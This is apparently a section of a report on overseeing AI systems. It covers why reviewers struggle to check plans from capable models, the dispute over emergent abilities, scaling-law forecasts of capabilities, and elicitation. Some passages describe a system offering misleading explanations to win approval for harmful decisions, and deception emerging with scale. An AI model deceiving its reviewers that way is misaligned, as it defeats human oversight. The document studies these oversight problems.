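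Reviewers can't check a plan by reading it if they don't know the principles it relies on. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics. They could test the design by building it and feeling the cold air, but reviewers can't safely test a plan this way if it might do serious and permanent damage.

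It can also be easy to check that a plan achieves its purpose and very hard to check that it does nothing else. If an AI system proposed a new way to run a power grid, engineers might quickly confirm that it would save money. To confirm that it had no dangerous weakness, they would have to consider all the ways the grid could fail, which may be as hard as designing the plan.

Asking the system to explain itself helps only if the explanation is honest. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that unless reviewers can follow the whole calculation behind a decision, they will find several simpler explanations that fit it equally well. A system that wanted approval for a harmful decision could offer whichever explanation made the decision look good, and the more it knew about the reviewers, the better it could do this. Brcic and Yampolskiy give only a proof sketch, but they note that the problem is familiar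 from courts and politics.

Reviewers might try to look inside the model instead. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or they may have discarded information that the network no longer needed to choose its move. In either case, a reviewer who looked only for familiar concepts would miss much of what led to the decision.

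Reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting every plan they don't understand, but they will then reject many good plans, including some that they wanted a more capable system to produce. For example, a go professional with a veto over AlphaGo's moves might well have blocked move 37.

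## Abilities that appear abruptly as models grow

Overseers of a new language model may not know what it is good at, whereas people watching AlphaGo knew it was good at go. This is because some abilities seem to be missing from small language models and present in larger ones. If so, tests of today's models give little warning of what the next ones will do. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often this happens and whether the jumps come from the models or from the way people score them.

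### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Models up to some size score no better than guessing, and larger ones score well above that level. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would also do no better than guessing. CSET notes that the definition doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability, although the paper's argument relies on both.

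Wei and colleagues took most of their examples from other researchers' published results. Many involved few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern without further training. One benchmark mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On the MMLU exam, the scores of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla jumped much as Gopher's did.

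The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which scored above chance with broadly the same design as GPT-3, 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times GPT-3's compute.

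These results describe the models of 2020 to 2022, and the size at which an ability appears can vary between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored about as well as guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. They also report that one method of training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with 68 billion parameters or more. Another group soon got a similar result with an 11-billion-parameter model.

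### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

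| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the score. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors and adds 49 points. A graph of the last column would appear to show a sudden breakthrough, even though the model had improved steadily.

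The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the model gives to the correct token, so p = e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is e^(−n × loss). A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a steep rise in score, and the rise starts later for longer answers.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. The model in the first row of the table gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a 100-question test it would score zero about 91% of the time and appear to have no ability at all.

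Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with size. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the strict measure. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't really independent, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. "Smooth" is a loose description, though, because they tested only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

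Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, both of which give full marks or nothing. This would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. For a more direct test, they used LaMDA, whose answers were public. The jumps in its scores on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

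Researchers have also created sudden jumps in measured ability on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted how many photographs each network reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

The paper's limitations section says only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that its results don't rule out real ones in large language models. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The science committee of the US House of Representatives went further, according to CSET, and wrote that rigorous statistics had debunked the 2022 paper.

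The disagreement is only partial. Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could make steady improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved as small models grew, even while scores stayed flat. They thought this was an incomplete explanation because jumps also appear on tasks where the answer is a single choice.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

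In many uses, only the whole answer matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person or fails. If a model goes from getting 11% of answers completely right to 60%, people can use it for things they couldn't before, even if its loss fell smoothly. CSET makes this point and adds that Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute it. They claim that a smoother measure could have predicted the jump.

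So far, researchers have mostly found the smoother measure after seeing the jump. It is easy to give partial credit for a sum, but much harder for a plan for a biological attack. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring such plans. It isn't obvious which easily measured quantity would rise steadily as models came closer to being useful for this work.

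Abrupt gains on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because a one-letter answer has no chain of token probabilities to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the scoring cutoff. On a question with two options, a model whose confidence in the right one rises from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks. But the average over thousands of questions will jump only if many of them cross the cutoff at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

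Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found abrupt jumps in ability that remained when they changed the scoring metric. They compared models by pretraining loss because model size can be a poor guide to ability. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on more text, had outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

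Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of math word problems in English and Chinese. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 11%. Scores then began to climb.

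For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the models gave to the right option, a measure with no cutoff. It stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers, but they weren't learning which answers were right. Until the threshold, the score was no better than 0.75, the result of giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

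This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every threshold, but it covers only two kinds of task, and only the exams had the smoother measures. The scores also climbed gradually once they rose above chance, so only the start of the climb was abrupt. A reading test in much the same format improved from the start, which suggests that the models weren't just learning to answer with a letter. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks were harder. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

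A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that no increase in size removes and N₀ and α are constants, the loss reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

In fitted scaling laws α is usually small, so the predicted model size is very sensitive to errors in the estimated gap η − L∞. If α were 0.1 and the gap were 10% smaller than a forecaster estimated, the model would have to be nearly three times as large as expected.

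### Abrupt changes within a training run

A network can also change abruptly during a single training run. In 2022, Power and colleagues described such a change, which they named grokking. They trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some of the entries held back. A network first memorised the entries it was trained on but did poorly on the missing ones. Long after it had finished memorising, its accuracy on the missing entries rose to almost 100%. Anyone who stopped the run when the training score levelled off would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

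Grokking occurs when a network is trained many times on a small set of examples. Large language models are trained on far more text than they can memorise, so it isn't clear how much we can learn about them from grokking. Du and colleagues suggest that a model still learning most of its training text may already have fitted particular patterns in it, such as addition, and could go through a similar change for those patterns alone.

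Induction heads are an example from language models. An attention head is a part of the network that brings in information from earlier in the text, and an induction head uses that information to continue repeated patterns. If "Vernor" was followed by "Vinge" earlier in a document, an induction head makes "Vinge" more likely the next time "Vernor" appears. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form within a short period early in training, in models with at least two layers. During that period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve has a small bump. The evidence that the heads cause the improvement is strongest for very small models.

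Few-shot prompting depends on using earlier text in this way, so one internal change could affect many benchmarks at once. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) mention an argument that many so-called emergent abilities arise because larger models get predictably better at using examples in the prompt and benefit more from training to follow instructions.

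A task may also need several skills, so that a model can't do it until it learns the last of them. Michaud and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind, in which training text consists of many separate skills and larger networks have room for more of them. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis interesting but say it needs more study. If it is right, a model missing one of the ten skills a task needs could score the same as a model missing all ten.

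Developers can test copies of a model saved during a training run to see whether an ability appeared abruptly and when, but a second run may turn out differently.

### Two models of the same size

Most graphs in this dispute show one model at each size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

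In their main experiment, the researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They made the task easier by having the models write the answer backwards and giving them markers to keep track of the digits. At many sizes, the scores split into a low group and a high group, so some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others of the same size had not.

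As the models grew, the share of successful runs (those with accuracy above 20%) mostly rose gradually, as did the average score among those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably score near the most common value each time, and so would see a jump.

Suppose that a model's chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing every model fail up to some size and every larger model succeed. This looks like a threshold, but the apparent threshold could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In nearly all the other cases, some larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

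Zhao and colleagues found both jumps and smooth lines on a second task, in which models practised counting in sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to count through 60. With the same data and settings, the score jumped at a particular model size for one random seed and rose in an almost straight line for another. Using the same seed at two sizes doesn't give the networks related starting parameters, so each line is a series of separate random draws.

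Some of the thresholds were real. On the addition task, highly successful runs suddenly appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. On the counting task, models with a single layer always failed on the longer sequences, however wide the layer was, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. But success first became possible at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would tend to notice only the larger threshold and mistake it for the minimum.

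Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the split, because Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no cutoff. This finding challenges both the expectation that a better metric will smooth out every jump and the idea that an ability belongs to a particular model size.

The researchers saw a similar split in grammar. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, most models scored around 70% on such sentences. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100%,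 but some scored zero. Both rules give perfect scores on ordinary sentences, so a tester using only those couldn't have told the two groups apart.

It would cost far too much to train a large language model hundreds of times. As a substitute, Zhao and colleagues took finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the versions with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored 25% or more. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters nearly all reached at least the level of guessing. (The main text gives 80 runs for the larger model, while an appendix gives 20.)

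This part is weaker evidence about large models. All the runs shared most of a finished network, and the groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. We don't know how often two full-scale training runs with different seeds would produce models with different abilities. Training loss, which developers can forecast, wouldn't necessarily reveal such a difference. In these experiments it formed a single smooth cluster across seeds, even when MMLU scores split into two groups.

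### The argument over the word "emergence"

Part of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. Krakauer and colleagues, complex-systems researchers affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, object that AI researchers have taken a technical term and dropped most of its meaning. In their field, a property is emergent, whether or not it appears suddenly, if a system becomes organised in a way that allows a simpler description, which can be used to predict the system's behaviour without the small details. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following any of its molecules.

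A sudden improvement can also occur without emergence in this sense. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds its final loop, but nobody would call the finished program emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that a jump in a benchmark score is comparable to water freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines enormous amounts of human text with billions of interacting parameters.

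Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to look inside the network for a simplified internal model before calling an ability emergent. One candidate is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It formed an internal representation of the board without any change in scale. But they consider even this case unproven, partly because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics".

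Other definitions are in use. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes three from a review by Rogers and Luccioni: a property that a model was not explicitly trained to have, one that it learned from its pretraining data, and one that appears sharply and unpredictably. A translation ability that nobody trained for and that improved steadily with size would be emergent under the first definition but not the third. CSET observes that, in the broadest sense, all of a neural network's abilities are emergent because nobody designs them directly.

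*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) offers perhaps the most practical definition, treating emergence as a property of a particular combination of model family, task, metric and prompting method. Under this definition, the objection about scoring does not refute a claim of emergence, because changing the metric creates a different case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested, and it is likely to remain so without an agreed definition.

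The complexity scientists' objection to the word "emergent" is fair, but an unexpected ability poses the same problem for an overseer whether or not the word applies.

### A score of zero

Suppose a company tests whether its model can carry out a cyberattack that takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model fails all 100 attempts. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each step 1% of the time would almost certainly get this result, and a model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time would get it about nine times out of ten. The second model is much closer to being dangerous, so a score of zero on today's model doesn't show how far away the ability is.

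Partial credit would separate these two models, but it doesn't always help. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the probability of the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The zero may also have resulted from an unlucky random seed, in which case another training run of the same size could produce a model that succeeds.

A convincing explanation for a model's failure can be wrong. GPT-3's developers gave a plausible technical explanation for its poor results on Word in Context, but a larger model of much the same design could later do the task. An overseer who relied on their explanation would have expected that the ability required a new kind of model.

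Even a score that falls as models grow may not keep falling. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, and larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more of them. On a multiple-choice version of the test, DeepMind's Gopher did no better than chance at its smaller sizes, but scored more than 20 points above chance at 280 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warn that risks could also emerge in this way, possibly including unintended deception and hidden vulnerabilities.

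This matters most to a company that plans to add safeguards once a model starts to pass tests for a dangerous ability. If scores go from zero to 60% in one generation, the company's first warning will come from a model that already has the ability. The company will then have to build the safeguards while the model is on its servers and its staff may already be using it.

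## Forecasting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

A company would have more time to build safeguards if it could forecast a model's abilities before training finished. Developers already forecast a large model's pretraining loss from the results of smaller ones, and researchers have tried to extend the method to scores on particular tasks. They have had some success with abilities that smaller models already show in a weak form. It is much harder to forecast an ability that no existing model has.

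### Extrapolating the loss

The simple power law given earlier treats loss as if it could fall to zero. A more realistic formula adds a floor:

L(C) = c + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, and the other term shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a developer plans a large training run and first trains three small models, using a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the large run's compute. Their losses are 3.1, 2.3 and 1.9. The first hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.8, and the second cut it by 0.4. If each further hundredfold increase cuts the loss by half as much as the one before, the next two will cut it by 0.2 and 0.1, so the large model's loss will be 1.6. The formula for this pattern is L(C) = 1.5 + 0.1 × C^(−0.15), where L is the loss and C is compute as a fraction of the large run's.

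If the third small model had scored 1.92 instead of 1.90, perhaps because of a badly chosen setting, the same calculation would have given about 1.65. An error of 0.02 in the measurement becomes an error of 0.05 in the forecast. That matters a lot this close to the floor, where lowering the loss from 1.65 to 1.60 takes about fifteen times as much compute by the original formula.

### The GPT-4 forecast

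The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which had been kept out of the training data. It fitted a formula that included a minimum loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no results from the GPT-4 run. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate.

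OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For each problem, it estimated the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. It then averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, and this average roughly followed a power law. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so progress on hard problems shows up early.

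The method works only on problems that even the small models sometimes solve, because a success rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its published graph shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

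The company acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the prompt shows several bets in which the good ones happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose. The model must then decide whether another bet was worth taking, but this time the result doesn't match the odds, such as a good bet that lost. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, apparently because they learned to judge a bet by its result. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction.

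### From compute to loss to score

Developers often forecast a task score by predicting the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss, and either step can go wrong.

The loss depends partly on how a developer divides the compute between a larger model and more training text. A common formula has a separate term for each:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/pᶥ + η/dᵏ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and the other symbols are constants. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then, developers had trained GPT-3 and other large models on too little text.

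Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame many unreliable scaling laws on poorly chosen training settings, such as how strongly the algorithm adjusts the parameters at each step. When they tried only four combinations of settings for each small model, they couldn't see a scaling law at all, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Even with well-chosen settings, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

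The next step, from loss to score, is easiest to justify when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes, designs and settings differ. This helps a developer compare two designs, but it doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached. The finding probably also has exceptions, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random seeds, exam scores split into two groups although the training losses did not.

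The relation between loss and ability can change with the training data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same trend when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

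### How many tasks scale reliably

The same paper is the source of a widely cited figure, that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and called 18 of them predictable. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

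where a, b and c are fitted constants. On the other 28 tasks, the scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before climbing suddenly.

This count describes the shapes of the curves, not how many forecasts came true. Researchers might be able to forecast performance on some of the 28 irregular tasks with a more flexible formula, and a regular trend could change for models larger than any tested.

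The count also depends on how researchers run their tests. A second study included ten of the tasks, and three behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which offered more answer choices. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study, because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues think that better techniques may eventually make such forecasts routine. For now, a developer has to check that a test scales predictably under its own conditions before relying on the trend.

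### The wrong answers matter too

Many of these tests are multiple-choice, which makes them easy to mark but also makes a model's scores hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this problem to the probabilities that models give to the wrong options (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-option question, and is marked on the option it finds most probable. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is marked correct. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it is marked wrong. So even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability wouldn't be enough to predict the score.

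A model can even start getting a question wrong as its loss improves. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. If a larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.12, the right answer has become five times as likely, but the larger model chooses the wrong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on 12 benchmarks with five families of models. For each question in a set of school science questions, they calculated the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the right answer's probability. The correlation was above 0.75, where 1 is perfect, for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability given to the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

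These fluctuations don't cancel out over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes whether the model's answer is marked correct only if one of those options is nearly as probable as the right answer, so gains on some questions needn't balance losses on others. The Brier score can smooth out an apparent jump, but it is still hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

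One possible solution is to forecast the probability that the larger model will assign to every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such forecasts would work.

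### Finding a trend when small models score zero

If every small model fails a test, there is no trend in the scores to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, deal with this by fine-tuning the small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, meaning when they were weaker, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made the ability appear in even weaker models.

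The researchers fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on different numbers of examples, D, and estimated the loss E at which scores began to rise. They fitted the formula

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They then extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the larger models began to improve. This margin is wider than it sounds. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 on a difficult programming test, a fall in loss of 0.15 corresponded to going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. (Nobody could check that forecast, because it was about a model that Meta hadn't trained.)

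The method also works only a short way ahead. On the MMLU exam, it could predict an ability from models trained with up to 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed. The figure was 3.9 times for math word problems and about two times for the other two benchmarks. A forecast made from GPT-3 with this range would not have reached PaLM, which used about eight times as much compute. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, which started from abilities that the small models already had.

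In a newer approach, described in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), researchers give small models part of a worked solution as a hint and measure how accuracy rises as they reveal more. Models that score almost nothing without hints start to succeed when the hints are long enough, and longer hints have much the same effect as extra compute. The researchers fit one formula to the effects of hints and compute, then use it to forecast a large model's score without hints.

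Researchers forecast a larger model's accuracy on math word problems to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The larger model's actual accuracy was 25.9%, and a standard extrapolation was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three math and general-knowledge tests, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

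The 3-point result came from a version in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each word the smaller model wrote. So a developer needs either correct solutions or a model that is already better at the task. For a dangerous ability that no model has yet, experts would have to write the solutions, and a correct plan for a biological attack would itself be dangerous. The main comparison also leaves out model families that never scored above zero, so it doesn't show how often the method would forecast an ability that fails to appear.

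### Learning from other people's models

Developers can use small models that others have published instead of training a new series. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) use the correlations between different models' benchmark scores to infer an underlying level of ability. They then relate that level both to compute and to the score they want to forecast. This method draws on many model families at once, but if every published model fails a test, researchers have no trend to extrapolate.

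Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score a developer could reasonably hope for with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results from about 7,000 model versions, most of them trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. They then checked whether the curves still held for models released in the following months.

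The curve held well on four benchmarks, where the share of new models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That still means up to 4% of models could beat the curve, twice as many as intended. On difficult math problems, newer models kept exceeding the old limit without using more pretraining compute. Across the six benchmarks, a prediction that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve, so knowing the compute helped only modestly.

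Zhang and colleagues tested the curves only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so their results are evidence about how well a limit lasts over time, not about what a much larger model could do. They also note that a new training recipe could raise the limit. An overseer would learn that the limit had risen only after some models had exceeded the old one.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

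Once training has started, a developer can use early results from the run to forecast later ones. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to do this, using records of other models' training runs. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 pieces of text, and forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%. The separate probabilities contain information that averaging them into a single loss would remove.

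Over 66 tasks, the neural network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula an advantage by supplying the true future loss. But some scores hardly varied. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training records gave an error of only 3.9 points, which the neural network reduced to 2.0. The records came from models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It is encouraging that the forecasts also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, but these are still small for modern language models.

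In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that models with similar loss can have very different abilities. They give a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each next token. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. A model may predict an expert's solution quite well before it can produce one itself, so these measures can improve while its test score is still no better than guessing.

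The researchers fitted each measure to early copies of a model, chose the one that best predicted somewhat later copies, and used it to forecast the final score. For a single 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast scores on ten benchmarks from about an eighteenth of the training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from compute. But one of the two simpler methods did better on five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of them the new method was wrong by 6.9 points. A developer wouldn't know in advance which method to trust for a given benchmark.

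### Deciding on safeguards before the run ends

All of these methods need an existing test, so they would not have revealed the ability to predict reoffending, which no ordinary test checked for. They also forecast only what a model can do when it tries a task, not how it will behave when it hasn't been given one.

A change of training method can make a trend irrelevant. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used small models trained in the same way. If a developer adds a stage of training that the small models didn't go through, the trend may not hold for the new model. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the standard formula's error was about four times as large for models with different training data, sizes and designs as for repeat runs of familiar models. It is also unclear how well forecasts work for agents. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills,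 and Patel and colleagues didn't test their measures on agents.

Average scores also hide rare failures. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, its success rate falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. A forecast that is off by 2 percentage points, or 200 tasks in 10,000, can't show whether such a failure will become more common.

Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of hacking, and forecasts that the model in training will reach 45%. The median error is 4.3 points, so half of all forecasts miss by more than that, and the company shouldn't assume it can wait to add safeguards. It might instead plan for a higher score that the model has only a 10% chance of exceeding. But if it does this for ten dangerous abilities, and the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of underestimating at least one.

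A forecast is therefore a better reason to start work on safeguards than to delay it. If small models trained by the same method already succeed occasionally, and the trend suggests that the large one will succeed often, the company has good reason to prepare before the training run ends. A forecast that an ability won't appear is much weaker evidence, particularly if every small model scores zero. Missing an ability is also a worse mistake than a false alarm, because it could leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while a false alarm wastes some engineers' time.

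The company can test saved copies of the model during the training run and revise its initial forecast as the gap between the latest copy and the finished model shrinks. If a copy does much better than expected, the company can pause the run while it finds out why, provided it has agreed beforehand to do so.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A public record that included failed forecasts would give developers a much better idea of how large a safety margin they need.

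## Abilities that depend on how a finished model is used

A forecast of a model's score assumes particular test conditions, and the same finished model can score very differently under others. Without changing the model's parameters, a user can give it a better prompt, tools, more time or more attempts. A trained model's level of capability therefore depends on how it is used. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show the most it can do.

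### Getting more from the same parameters

The easiest way to get more out of a finished model is to change the prompt. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can do little work on a math problem if it must answer immediately. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its steps first, which allows more calculation and makes each step part of the input for the next. Many developers now offer a setting for how long a model reasons this way before it answers.

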